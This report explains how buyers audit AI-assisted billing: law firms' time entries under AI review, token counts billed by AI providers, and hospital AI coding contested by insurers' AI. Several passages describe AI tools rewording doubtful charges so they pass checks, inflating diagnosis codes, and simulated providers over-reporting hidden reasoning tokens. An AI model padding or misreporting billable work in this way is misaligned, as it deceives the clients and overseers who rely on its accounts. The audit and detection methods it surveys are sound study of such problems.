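A buyer could also remove differences in style before judging. Żatuchin cites a study in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half. The buyer could go further and have an AI extract the price, delivery date and specifications from every bid into the same form, much as Laurito and colleagues did with the product descriptions. The CV results also suggest that a judge relies less on the writing when it has more facts about the candidate. An AI could have written those facts too, so the buyer would still need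 outside evidence that they are true.

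## Law firms' invoices and their clients' AI bill review

Clients also judge a law firm's invoice largely by its wording. The invoice is a list of time entries, each with a date, a lawyer, the hours worked, an hourly rate and a *narrative* (a line or two describing the work). Many corporate and insurance clients send their firms *billing guidelines*, which set out what a firm may charge for and how it must describe the work. The guidelines might rule out charges for clerical tasks or require a code for each type of work.

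Some of these clients now use AI to compare invoices with the guidelines. They include several Fortune 500 companies, according to LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4*.

### One entry through a check

LITE Lab@HKU's *Time Entry Audit Assistant* (2026), a University of Hong Kong guide to building an AI checker for draft time entries, gives this example of a bad entry: "Call with colleague; email to client; review agreement – 3.00 hrs". This is *block billing*, which means lumping several tasks under one charge. The client can't tell whether the email took five minutes or an hour.

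At $600 an hour, the charge is $1,800. The client's AI finds three tasks but only one time figure, so it applies the block-billing rule. Under the guidelines used for the experiment in *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), the penalty is a 50% cut or outright rejection. With the cut, the client pays $900.

If the firm had billed 0.6 hours for the call, 0.5 for the email and 1.9 for the agreement, the entries would have passed and the client would have paid $1,800. Either way, the checker does not determine how long the lawyer worked.

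### Models against human reviewers

Whitehouse and colleagues compared how well people and language models do this kind of checking. They used 50 invoices, some of them synthetic, with 492 line items altogether, and a panel of legal experts set the correct answers. The human reviewers were early-career lawyers, experienced lawyers and legal operations professionals, who manage a legal department's spending and suppliers. Both the reviewers and the models saw only the invoices and the guidelines.

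| | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions on whole invoices | 92% | 72% (best group) |
| F-score on line items | 81% | 43% (best group) |
| Time per invoice | 3.6 seconds | 194 to 316 seconds |

No single model achieved all of this. The one that took 3.6 seconds was not the one that scored 81%.

The models' lead on line items is large, but a client can't tell from an F-score how many bad charges a checker would catch. A checker that catches 70% of bad charges, and is right 96% of the time when it flags a charge, scores 81%. So does one that catches 96% of them and is right 70% of the time. The first would miss far more overcharges, and the second would cause far more disputes with the firm. The result for whole invoices is less certain, because the 20-point gap amounts to only ten invoices.

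The researchers all work for Onit, which sells invoice-review software. The models date from April 2025 or earlier, and no newer public test on legal invoices seems to exist. Onit was still citing these results in its *Why Legal Billing Guidelines Aren’t Enough for Matter-Level Invoice Review*. Current models are much more capable, so they would probably apply written rules at least as well.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes a task on ordinary supplier invoices. An AI has to build a tool that screens 60 invoices against what the buyer and supplier agreed. The AI doesn't receive the decision rule, and its examples leave out several types of fault, so it has to ask the customer what counts as a fault. This is closer to a real client's position than a test that supplies all the rules.

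Legal billing guidelines also leave things out. Onit gives the example of a partner who bills $950 an hour although the agreement for that case caps the rate at $850. A checker with only the general guidelines may pass the charge, which would cost the client an extra $300 for three hours' work. It might also reject travel that the client had approved in advance. The client can fix both problems by giving the checker the agreement. But the agreement doesn't show how long the lawyer worked either, and the models and expert panel in the experiment couldn't have known.

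### Checking the bill before the client does

Whitehouse and colleagues left open whether law firms would adjust their billing once clients used AI to review it. Software companies now sell firms several tools for doing so.

Some AI tools draft lawyers' time entries. Many lawyers reconstruct their days from memory, hours or days later, according to *How AI Is Transforming Time Capture in Law Firms* (Alshak and Grady, 2026). (Alshak runs a company that sells such a tool.) Relying on memory leads to honest errors and to block billing, because a lawyer who remembers three tasks and a total of three hours tends to list the tasks together with only the total. Software that records each task as it happens can prevent both.

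AI time tracking can also make the bill larger. Kakon, in *AI Time Tracking for Law Firms With Complex Billing*, suggests that firms with poor timekeeping recover one to three more billable hours per lawyer each week. Kakon works for PointOne, another seller, and the estimate rests partly on vendors' own case studies. If the work was real, the client has no grounds to object, but a reader of the invoice can't tell recovered hours from invented ones. The problem is worse for old work, and PointOne offers in *Best AI Time Tracking Tools for Lawyers (2027)* to rebuild entries up to two years old.

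Other tools test the entries against the client's guidelines. Elite, which sells billing software to law firms, converts the guidelines into rules and applies them when a lawyer enters time, when the firm reviews the draft bill and at billing. In April 2026 it added a check for "doubtful necessity", meaning work the client may consider unnecessary.

The firm's checker and the client's checker therefore use the same guidelines and will tend to flag the same entries, even if their models come from different families. The overcharges that still reach the client will mostly be ones that the guidelines don't cover or that the narrative doesn't reveal.

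### Corrected errors and reworded charges

A firm's own check can remove real errors, but it can also help doubtful charges appear to comply with the client's billing rules. Suppose the firm's AI flags the three-hour entry and the lawyer splits it into 0.6, 0.5 and 1.9 hours. If those are the true times, the lawyer has corrected an error, and the client pays the full $1,800 the work is worth instead of half. But if reviewing the agreement took only 0.9 hours and the lawyer recorded 1.9 to keep the total at three, the client pays $1,800 for work worth $1,200.

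The invoice's wording is the same in both cases, so even a better model couldn't tell them apart from the narrative alone.

The block-billing rule can favour dishonest firms, because an honest lawyer with careless records loses $900 on this entry, while a lawyer who pads bills carefully loses nothing.

Whether a rewrite is honest depends on where the added detail comes from. For each flagged entry, the checker in the LITE Lab@HKU guide suggests a new line that separates the tasks or adds detail. The guide lets the user connect emails and meetings, which could supply true details. Without such records, the AI can only guess how the three hours were divided, and a hurried lawyer may accept the guess.

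Some vendors say their products help get bills accepted. Kakon writes that AI narratives avoid prohibited terms and "include enough detail to pass eBilling review". Roy, in *From Creators to Reviewers*, describes a product from the software company Aderant that drafts entries from recorded activity and from the firm's past billing edits and corrections. Such a product could learn which wording clients pay for, whether or not it is accurate, without anyone at the firm intending to deceive. Neither vendor's account shows that this has happened.

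The lawyer Stephen Embry, writing in Above the Law, welcomes Elite's tool because it would remind busy lawyers to explain why their work was needed. Such explanations help clients who want to understand the bill. But Embry also warns that lawyers who rely on the tool blindly could submit entries that "don't match what was done".

There is some evidence that changes in wording alone can influence an AI reviewer. In *Review Arcade* (2026), AI models made superficial edits to research papers, and the overall score from AI reviewers rose for 36% of the papers. A billing check that applies fixed rules may be harder to influence than a general quality score, but a judgement about whether work was necessary is probably more like the quality score.

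Lawyers may also have a personal reason to get doubtful entries accepted. In a 2026 survey by BigHand, another legal software company, 46% of large law firms said they had introduced pay incentives or penalties to reduce write-downs, which are cuts to the billed amount. A lawyer can reduce write-downs by keeping better records or by writing more persuasive narratives. If the client only strikes out the charges it catches, the firm also risks little by billing doubtful entries, apart from the client's trust.

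### Rejections, reductions and appeals

The best public data come from Elite (2026), which analysed bills from about 400 firms, including roughly half of the 200 largest in the US. The share of invoices that clients rejected rose from 11% to 18% in 2025. Elite attributes the rise to clients' use of AI, not to a sudden decline in billing quality. That explanation is plausible, but the data don't show which clients used AI, and Elite sells products meant to reduce rejections. Bacudo (2026) points out in *AI invoice checks drive law firms' rejection rates up* that the study also doesn't break the figures down by practice area, region or type of client.

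A firm can revise a rejected invoice and send it again, so a rejection doesn't necessarily save the client money. The rise could mean that clients caught more bad charges, enforced minor rules more strictly or raised more false alarms.

Elite also lists the most common reasons for fee reductions:

| Reason | Share of fee reductions |
|---|---|
| Rate not approved or different from the agreed one | 23.9% |
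| Administrative or clerical work | 16.0% |
| Vague or poor description | 7.6% |
| Excessive or unsupported time | 7.3% |

A firm can't get charges in the largest category past the client's checker by rewording them, provided the checker has the agreed rates. It can easily reword vague descriptions, and it may be able to make clerical work sound like legal work. Excessive time is the category closest to padding. Its small share could mean that padding is rare, or that checkers seldom detect it.

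Figures from firms that check their own bills are just as hard to interpret. eBillingHub's *Leading Canadian Law Firm* (2025), a case study of one of Elite's customers, reports that monthly rejections fell from 2,500 to 200 after the firm began receiving warnings before submission. Elite also claims its checking tool halves write-offs and write-downs. Neither figure separates corrected charges from reworded ones.

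A client can lose more money while its rejection rate falls. Suppose 100 entries break the client's guidelines, 70 through honest errors and 30 through padding. The client's checker catches 80% of each kind, so six padded entries get through. The firm then buys software that finds all 100, corrects the 70 errors and rewords the 30 padded entries so that they pass. The client now rejects nothing and pays for all 30 padded entries.

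Wolters Kluwer's *LegalVIEW BillAnalyzer* (2024) claims that its AI-supported review service cuts clients' legal spending by as much as 10%. This is a seller's best case, and it doesn't show how much of the saving came from removing unjustified charges. Nine in ten firms in the BigHand survey reported increased discounts and write-downs, but the survey didn't separate the effect of AI review from ordinary bargaining over price.

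There seem to be no public figures on how often firms appeal AI-made cuts, how often they win, or how disputes have changed since both sides adopted AI. Appeals would be a weak measure of mistaken cuts, because firms let many cuts stand. In Above the Law, Embry explains that fighting a $500 cut to a $5,000 bill takes more unpaid time than it is worth, and that clients tend to trust the reviewer. Embry expects tools like Elite's to make appeals easier by giving firms evidence that an entry complied. If so, appeals could increase even if the clients' checkers don't make more mistakes.

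According to Thomson Reuters, firms and clients also tell each other little about their use of AI, which makes such figures harder to collect.

### Evidence beyond the narrative

The client already has some independent evidence of the firm's hours. It can look up when the firm's email arrived and how long it was, or check the length of a call that its own staff joined. These checks are easy and the firm can't alter the records, but the records cover only work that involved the client.

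For the rest, the client could ask for the work itself. Dated drafts of an agreement would show whether the lawyer changed anything and roughly when, although they may not show whether the lawyer read it carefully. The checker also needs to know what to ask for. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) tested models on synthetic medical bills and found that all of them detected missing information better when given an explicit list of required documents. But the models' decisions weren't consistently more accurate overall than with a simpler method, and the system sometimes rejected correct judgements because the model hadn't quoted valid evidence for them.

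Giving an AI reviewer more detail can also expose a client's secrets. *When AI Reviews Your Legal Bills, What Else Is It Learning?* (Jayashankar, 2026) contrasts the billing entry "Prepare for deposition" with one that names a former finance chief and the disputed accounts. The detailed entry is far more useful to a bill reviewer, but it reveals the client's legal strategy to the company that runs the review software. In the US, sharing such details could weaken the client's right to keep them from its opponents. Jayashankar suggests that clients consider whether their billing guidelines require more detail than they need. A longer entry is also poor evidence of time worked, because an AI can write one in seconds.

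Activity logs may be a better compromise. The programs that draft time entries already record which application a lawyer was using, for which case and for how long. Kakon says they don't store the contents of documents. A client could write access to these logs into its contract and have its AI compare them with the bill. This would often reveal a review that took 0.9 hours but was billed as 1.9.

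However, the firm controls the logs. Lawyers using the product that Roy describes can pause the tracking or turn it off, and work away from a computer may not appear. A gap in the log is therefore a reason to question the bill, but it doesn't prove that the lawyer padded it. The log also can't prove that someone was working on a document just because it was open.

Clients can also compare costs across cases, lawyers and firms, an approach that Milliman's *Legal bill review software* (2026) contrasts with checking each invoice for compliance. If one firm averages five hours on routine contracts that take other firms three, the client has reason to ask why, even if the firm describes each entry well. The comparison can reveal a pattern of excess but can't prove that any particular charge is wrong, since the slower firm may have had harder contracts. It also won't reveal padding if all the firms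 pad by about the same amount.

AI can also make past billing times a poor guide to how long a task takes now. If a firm's AI cuts a four-hour task to one hour, a charge for four hours will still look normal next to last year's bills. The Alabama State Bar has warned lawyers to be open with clients about their use of AI so that they don't inflate bills, according to Law360's *Ala. State Bar Sets Guidance For Atty AI Use, Billing*. A client would still need activity logs, or an honest account from the firm, to know how long the task took.

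A fixed fee removes the firm's reason to pad hours. ABA Journal's *Firms may have to embrace changes in billing methods to succeed* reports that 47% of the firms BigHand surveyed had seen more demand for alternatives to ordinary hourly billing. But *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that among small and midsized firms, those that bill only by the hour outnumber those that charge only flat fees by nearly five to one, and that flat fees have become less common over the past year.

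Under a fixed fee, the firm gains by doing less work, so the client has to check the quality of the advice, which may be harder than checking the hours. The client also has to agree on a fair price, and if it bases that price on old hourly bills, it will keep paying for any padding they contained.

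## Checking an AI provider's bill for tokens

AI providers mostly bill by the token, a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model on its own computers and returns the answer with a count of the tokens used. The customer pays a fixed price per token, but only the provider can observe how many the model generated.

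Many models also write out long reasoning before they answer. Providers such as OpenAI and Google charge for this reasoning but show customers at most a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites a request to OpenAI's o4-mini in which 2,624 of the 2,950 billed output tokens were hidden. One run of OpenAI's o3 on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI cost $66,772, and by the paper's calculation, overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could account for more than $12,000 of a bill that size.

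### One sentence, two bills

A model builds text from a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which includes single characters and longer pieces, so it can produce the same word in several ways. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which can be two tokens (Dam, ascus) or four (Da, ma, s, cus).

Suppose a model writes "The oldest city is Damascus." in seven tokens, counting the full stop, and the provider charges $10 per million tokens. If the provider claims that the model used the four-token version of "Damascus", the customer pays for nine. For a million such sentences, the bills are:

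| Reported version of "Damascus" | Tokens per sentence | Bill at $10 per million tokens | Bill at $2.50 per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tokens | 7 | $70 | $70 |
| Four tokens | 9 | $90 | $70 |

The sentence has 28 characters either way, so the false count doesn't change the bill if the provider charges by the character.

### Why a price per token rewards over-reporting

In the model that Artola Velasco and colleagues use, the provider's profit on an answer is

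profit = price × tokens reported − cost × tokens generated

minus any cost of preparing a false report. Reporting more tokens raises the revenue but not the cost of generating the answer. The customer gets the same text and has nothing to notice. Competition can increase the temptation. A provider that reports twice the true count can advertise half the price of an honest rival, earn just as much per answer and attract the rival's customers.

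To remove this incentive, the price of a text has to be the same however the provider says the model split it. Since every character is also a token, the provider could report the text one character at a time. The price of "Dam" therefore has to equal the total price of "D", "a" and "m", and the same applies to every other token. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that if the price of a text is the sum of its tokens' prices, charging by the character is the only way to remove the incentive. Different characters could have different prices, but the simplest version charges the same for all of them.

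A provider can convert its price per token to a price per character by multiplying it by the average number of tokens per character. In the example this is 7/28, or 0.25, so $10 becomes $2.50. The average profit margin stays about the same, but the margin on individual answers varies. In a simulation with a small Llama model and an original margin of 20%, about 92% of answers remained profitable. The loss-making answers had fewer characters per token than average, as answers to non-English prompts often do.

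A price per character doesn't stop a provider from making its model wordier. Customers also still can't check the charge for hidden reasoning, because they can't count characters they can't see. If the provider charged only for the visible answer, it could lose money on hard questions with short answers.

A provider that falsified its counts would break its own terms of service and risk its reputation. Artola Velasco and colleagues argue that companies in other industries have taken such risks, for example by falsifying car emissions data, and that smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose. This makes over-reporting plausible, but their experiments simulate dishonest providers, so they aren't evidence that any real provider overcharges.

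### A statistical test for visible text

A customer who has the provider's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can run it on an answer and compare the token count with the one on the bill. But a model can split text in an unusual way, so a small difference doesn't prove that the provider lied. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test that allows for this. The test requires an independent auditor who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next token.

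1. The auditor sends a prompt and receives an answer, with the list of tokens that the provider says the model generated.
2. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write exactly that text. To do this, it has the model write the text again several times, blocks any token that would change the wording, and corrects for the effect of the blocking.
3. The auditor subtracts this estimate from the reported count. The difference, E, is the evidence from that answer.
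4. The auditor multiplies a running score, which starts at 1, by (1 + λE), where λ is a small positive number that sets how much weight each answer gets.
5. If the score exceeds 20, the auditor concludes that the provider is over-reporting. Otherwise it sends another prompt.

If the provider is honest, E averages zero, so the score has no tendency to rise. The score starts at 1 and, if λ is small enough, never falls below zero, so it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever exceeding 20. The risk of a false accusation is therefore at most 5%, however long the audit continues.

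If the provider over-reports, the score grows like compound interest. The researchers used λ = 0.07 for one Llama model. With that value, the score would pass 20 after 45 answers if E were exactly 1 for every answer, and after 16 if E were always 3. In practice E varies, so the number of answers needed does too.

In the experiments, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers, even though the providers added at most three tokens to each. It made no false accusations in 150 audits of each of three honest providers, with up to 100 answers per audit. The providers were simulated, and their models had at most about 8 billion parameters.

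The main obstacle is getting access to the model. Anyone can run this test on a model whose weights are public, but the owner of a closed model would have to give the auditor access. The EU's AI Act lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk systems in some circumstances, but the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, so it may not help in a billing dispute. If customers save the token lists they receive, the auditor can also test answers the provider gave before it knew about the audit.

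### Two audits for hidden reasoning

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, the auditor has no text to compare with the token count. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider commit to a record of the reasoning without revealing it. The provider turns each hidden token, and the block of text around it, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then combines these lists into a single short code, called a hash, and gives the code to the auditor. Changing any list later would change the code. The auditor asks for a random sample of the lists and checks that they match the code.

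This establishes the number of entries in the record, but some could be filler. Two small neural networks therefore check whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer. If a block fails, the auditor samples more before accusing the provider.

CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded records when the filler was three times as long as the real reasoning, which would quadruple the customer's bill for reasoning. When the filler was only 10%, it detected 40.1%. At that detection rate, padding is still profitable unless the fine is more than about 1.5 times the gain. Auditing many answers would improve the chance of catching a persistent offender but also produce more false alarms. One of the two networks misclassified about 12% of genuine blocks as irrelevant, perhaps because real reasoning includes dead ends. If CoIn wrongly flags a provider, the provider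 has to disclose the original reasoning to clear itself.

Wang and colleagues' system, PALACE, instead uses an AI model to estimate how long the hidden reasoning should have been. The provider releases sample prompts and answers with their reasoning, and the auditor trains a small model on them to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and answer. The auditor then compares the predictions with the customer's bills.

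The researchers tested PALACE on reasoning by DeepSeek models, using auditing models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true number:

| Type of question | Correct predictions, depending on the auditing model |
|---|---|
| General | 79% to 88% |
| Mathematics | 43% to 64% |
| Coding | 34% to 65% |
| Medical | 43% to 60% |

A single prediction is therefore weak evidence of overcharging. If an auditor flagged every bill more than 33% away from the prediction, it would flag more than a third of honest bills for mathematics, while a 30% overcharge could easily pass. Predicted totals for a whole set of questions are more useful. With one of the larger auditing models, they were off by about 6% to 14%, depending on the subject, so a customer could notice a 30% overcharge on a month's bill but probably not a 5% one. The errors might grow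 if the provider updated its model and the auditor didn't retrain its own.

CoIn and PALACE both rely on evidence from the provider. Wang and colleagues argue that cryptographic checks like CoIn's offer little assurance when the provider controls the whole process and can choose which data to reveal. PALACE depends on the provider for its training examples. Both audits are therefore probably better suited to finding honest mistakes, or to letting an honest provider show that its bills are reasonable, than to catching a determined cheat.

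### Attested hardware

Stronger proof would have to tie the token count to the computation itself. One way is to run the model and the token counter on *attested hardware*, a processor that signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key the provider can't access. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this as fast, but the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Liang Song, 2026) adds that it works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

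*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces TokenProv, a billing system for AI agents that make many requests through a broker, a company that passes requests on to different providers. A broker could charge for one genuine receipt twice and leave out another, so that the number of receipts still looked right. TokenProv matches exactly one receipt to every request that the saved records show a provider accepted. It can use either attested hardware or cryptographic proofs.

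With signed receipts, the system handled 94% to 107% as much work as one without these checks, and its own processing took 54 to 66 milliseconds per request. But a provider can sign a false receipt, so the customer also needs the attestation or a proof. These figures don't include the overhead of either. Even a correct bill can include requests the agent didn't need to make.

### Cryptographic proof

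With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the provider can prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model or its hidden reasoning. The customer can check the proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes far more computing than producing the answer did.

Published figures for how long a proof takes vary widely. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. It also repeats an estimate that another system, zkLLM, would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, assuming a separate proof for every token. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens, and newer systems prove a whole answer at once. Proving the 2,000-token answer that way at zkLLM's speed would take about 13 minutes.

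The newest systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) reports that one of them, FlashProve, needs 0.56 trillionths of a second per token for each parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 16 billion parameters per token, this is about 9 milliseconds per token, or 18 seconds for 2,000 tokens. According to Liang Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an efficient system takes to read the same text.

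The provider only has to prove the answers that auditors select. TokenProv lets it commit to its records when it issues the receipt and produce any proof later. If auditors selected one request in a hundred, FlashProve's average added computation would fall to less than one extra reading per request.

Systems such as FlashProve prove a simplified version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. The model the provider runs may give slightly different results, and then even an honest provider couldn't produce a valid proof. Liang Song's own system avoids this by checking random samples of the real computation. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. By default it allows errors in just under half of the computation, and lowering that limit to 10% would require about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

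*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and reveals only parts of it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and revealing an entry took a small fraction of a millisecond, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. This check gives less certainty than a proof of the whole computation.

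### Re-execution by a third party

An auditor could also run the model again and compare the results. This needs no special hardware or proofs, but the auditor must have the model's weights, the full prompt with any hidden instructions, and the random seed the provider used. Customers of closed models have only their own part of the prompt, so the provider would have to share the rest with an auditor that both sides trust. The auditor also has to allow for small numerical differences between computers, which can change the output even when the provider is honest.

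Rerunning an answer takes about as much computing as producing it did, so rechecking one answer in a hundred would add about 1% to the computing cost. The auditor's fee and the cost of keeping the model secure would be extra.

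## Hospital billing AI and insurers' AI in the United States

US hospitals, like AI providers, keep most of the records that support their own bills. A hospital's AI can now write many of those records and turn them into a claim, and an insurer's AI helps decide whether to pay it. The hospital is the supplier, the insurer is the buyer, and the AI-made work is the claim rather than the medical care. Employers and patients pay much of the cost through premiums and patients' share of each bill.

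### From a hospital stay to a payment

Suppose a woman gives birth by caesarean section and loses more blood than usual. The staff write notes, and the laboratory measures her haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. After she goes home, a coder reads the record and gives each condition a standard code. One of these codes is D62, for acute anaemia after heavy bleeding.

Software then sorts the stay into a *diagnosis-related group* (DRG), which determines the payment. Many groups have tiers, with a higher rate if the patient had a complication and a still higher rate for a major one. If an insurer pays $12,000 for a caesarean in the lowest tier and $14,000 in the next, adding D62 to an otherwise simple case brings the hospital an extra $2,000. The hospital receives the same amount whether it gave the patient a blood transfusion or iron tablets.

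Not every extra diagnosis has this effect. Cheryl Ericson, a specialist in clinical documentation, writes in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications. A hospital may report a secondary diagnosis if the condition required evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay or extra nursing. A second complication of the same grade normally adds nothing to the payment, so the hospital gains most from finding the first one.

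Hospitals looked for complications long before they had AI. Federal inspectors found that hospitals' bills to Medicare, the public insurance program for people aged 65 and over, shifted towards higher severity between 2014 and 2019. According to *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026), hospitals also code the same people more intensively after they turn 65 and join Medicare. Some of the increase may be due to age, but coding may also depend on who pays.

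### AI on both sides of the claim

Hospitals use *ambient scribes*, AI systems that draft notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. AI coding software then uses the note, laboratory results and older records to propose diagnoses to bill. A scribe records details that a rushed clinician might have lumped together, and those details can justify a higher-paying code for the same care (Fortune, 2026).

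In a survey of 43 non-profit hospital organisations in late 2024, 60% were testing or using ambient scribes and 45% were testing or using software that assigns codes autonomously.

Insurers also use AI before and after treatment. Before some treatments, the hospital or doctor must get the insurer's approval, called *prior authorization*. AI sorts these requests and helps staff decide them. *AI Coding Dispute Intensifies as Payers Challenge Rising Hospital Charges* (Gale, 2026) describes how insurers use AI after treatment to audit claims and issue denials. An insurer can also pay a claim at a lower level than the hospital billed, a practice called *downcoding*.

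The insurer UnitedHealth Group projects that AI could save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million, according to PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill*.

The insurer's AI often has less information than the hospital's. The hospital's coding software can search the whole medical record, while the claim sent to the insurer contains mainly codes. If the insurer's AI receives only D62, the code for anaemia caused by acute blood loss, using a model from a different family than the hospital's doesn't help it check whether the patient had anaemia. The insurer can ask for the record, but the hospital's AI may have written the notes in it.

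### The Blue Cross estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association represents 31 insurance companies that cover more than 100 million people. Its data company, Blue Health Intelligence, published a study of hospital coding in March 2026. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) covers claims from April 2022 to March 2025, only for DRGs that have tiers. The share of admissions in a higher tier rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals.

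The researchers then estimated what insurers would have spent if the mix of simple and complex admissions had stayed the same. For one type of admission, the calculation is roughly

extra spending = admissions × rise in complex share × price gap between tiers

If the share of 10,000 admissions billed at a higher-paying code rises by 5 percentage points, and that code pays $2,000 more, spending rises by $1 million. Wennberg and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient spending per member between 2023 and 2024 to more intensive coding. Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* reports extra spending of about $663 million for inpatient care and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care.

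Nothing in this formula refers to AI. It counts every cause of the shift, including sicker patients and better notes written by people.

In a second estimate, published in September 2026, the association put the extra cost of more intensive billing at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of this. Among patients having major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The association says treatment didn't increase to match.

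$942 million comes to less than $5 per year for each person the member companies insure. The two estimates cover overlapping periods, so their totals can't be added together.

### Anaemia codes and transfusions

The March study examined maternity admissions most closely. It compared hospitals where the share of these admissions with an anaemia code had grown by more than 30% with the rest:

| Maternity admissions | High-growth hospitals, spring 2022 | High-growth hospitals, early 2025 | Other hospitals, spring 2022 | Other hospitals, early 2025 |
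|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| With a transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Anaemia codes per transfusion | 5 | 10 | 7 | 7 |

The researchers argue that the high-growth hospitals recorded far more severe illness without treating it. In one Blue Cross document, Wennberg and colleagues put the cost of the extra codes at $22 million over the whole study, but the association's page gives the same sum for one year.

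In *Payer study* (2026), from HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, HFMA's Shawn Stack disputes judging a diagnosis of anaemia after childbirth by whether the patient had a transfusion. Doctors treat many cases with iron, medication or observation, so the lack of a transfusion doesn't make the diagnosis wrong. Ericson adds that initial treatment of heavy bleeding includes fluids and drugs that make the womb contract.

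The table supports part of this objection. Even the other hospitals recorded about seven anaemia codes for every transfusion, so a missing transfusion proves little about any one patient. The high-growth hospitals also started well below the others, which suggests that they had been missing real cases. However, catching up with the others would have raised their share only to about 8%, which would explain about half of the rise.

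In the remaining cases, the patients may have had mild anaemia that doctors would previously have left out of the record, or no anaemia at all. Claims data can't show which, but a doctor who reads the charts often can tell. One Blue Cross insurer had its own obstetrician audit maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions coded for anaemia had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria.

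If the audited cases were typical, no more than 4.7% of that system's maternity admissions had a valid anaemia code in 2024. At least 16 points of the 21-percentage-point rise would then be unsupported, which would be hard to explain by better documentation. But the insurer had chosen one of the most extreme systems in the country and had a financial interest in the result. The study doesn't give the number of cases audited or the exact criteria used. The audit is good evidence of serious over-coding at one hospital system, but it can't show how common the problem is.

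### Did AI cause the increase?

Claims don't record whether AI helped write them, so the researchers inferred AI use from the timing and from public announcements by hospitals and software companies. According to the association, one facility's complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced a switch to AI, compared with 0.9% at other facilities in its state. This is a single example, and the association doesn't explain how it chose the facility.

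The timing only partly fits AI as the cause. In the 10% of hospitals with the fastest growth in complex admissions, the share of such admissions rose by 13 percentage points, 7.4 of them by the end of 2023. Yet Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant AI adoption. Either some hospitals adopted AI earlier, or something else caused much of the rise.

A stronger study would use the date each hospital switched on its software, and compare the change in its coding with the change at similar hospitals that hadn't yet adopted it. Wennberg and colleagues say they weren't judging hospitals' intent or whether the codes were clinically appropriate. But Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, accepts that there may be "an element of correct coding" but thinks upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient had, is the likelier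 explanation (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

### The hospitals' reply

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) offers another explanation for the rise in complex cases. The population is ageing, chronic disease is more common, and simpler procedures have moved out of hospitals, so the remaining patients are sicker. The hospitals' case-mix index, a standard measure of severity, rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024.

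Ageing and a shift to outpatient care probably explain some of the overall rise, but the index is weak evidence for these trends. Hospitals calculate it from the DRGs they bill, so more intensive coding raises it even if patients are no sicker. The trends also don't explain why anaemia codes for new mothers tripled at some hospitals and barely changed at others.

The argument about past under-coding is stronger. Stack points out that hospitals have spent a decade trying to document illness more fully, and that AI tools often find conditions already in the record. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that companies selling the tools make a similar case. Ericson agrees that under-coding is only part of the explanation, writing that some consulting companies have stretched the anaemia diagnosis and that some hospitals may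 report it too often.

Insurers complain that hospitals upcode, and the American Hospital Association accuses insurers of doing the same. Private insurers run *Medicare Advantage* plans, and Medicare pays them more for sicker members. In 2025, Medicare's advisory commission reported that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. This suggests that both hospitals and insurers will add diagnoses when they gain from doing so, though it doesn't rebut the charge against hospitals.

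### Studies of AI scribes

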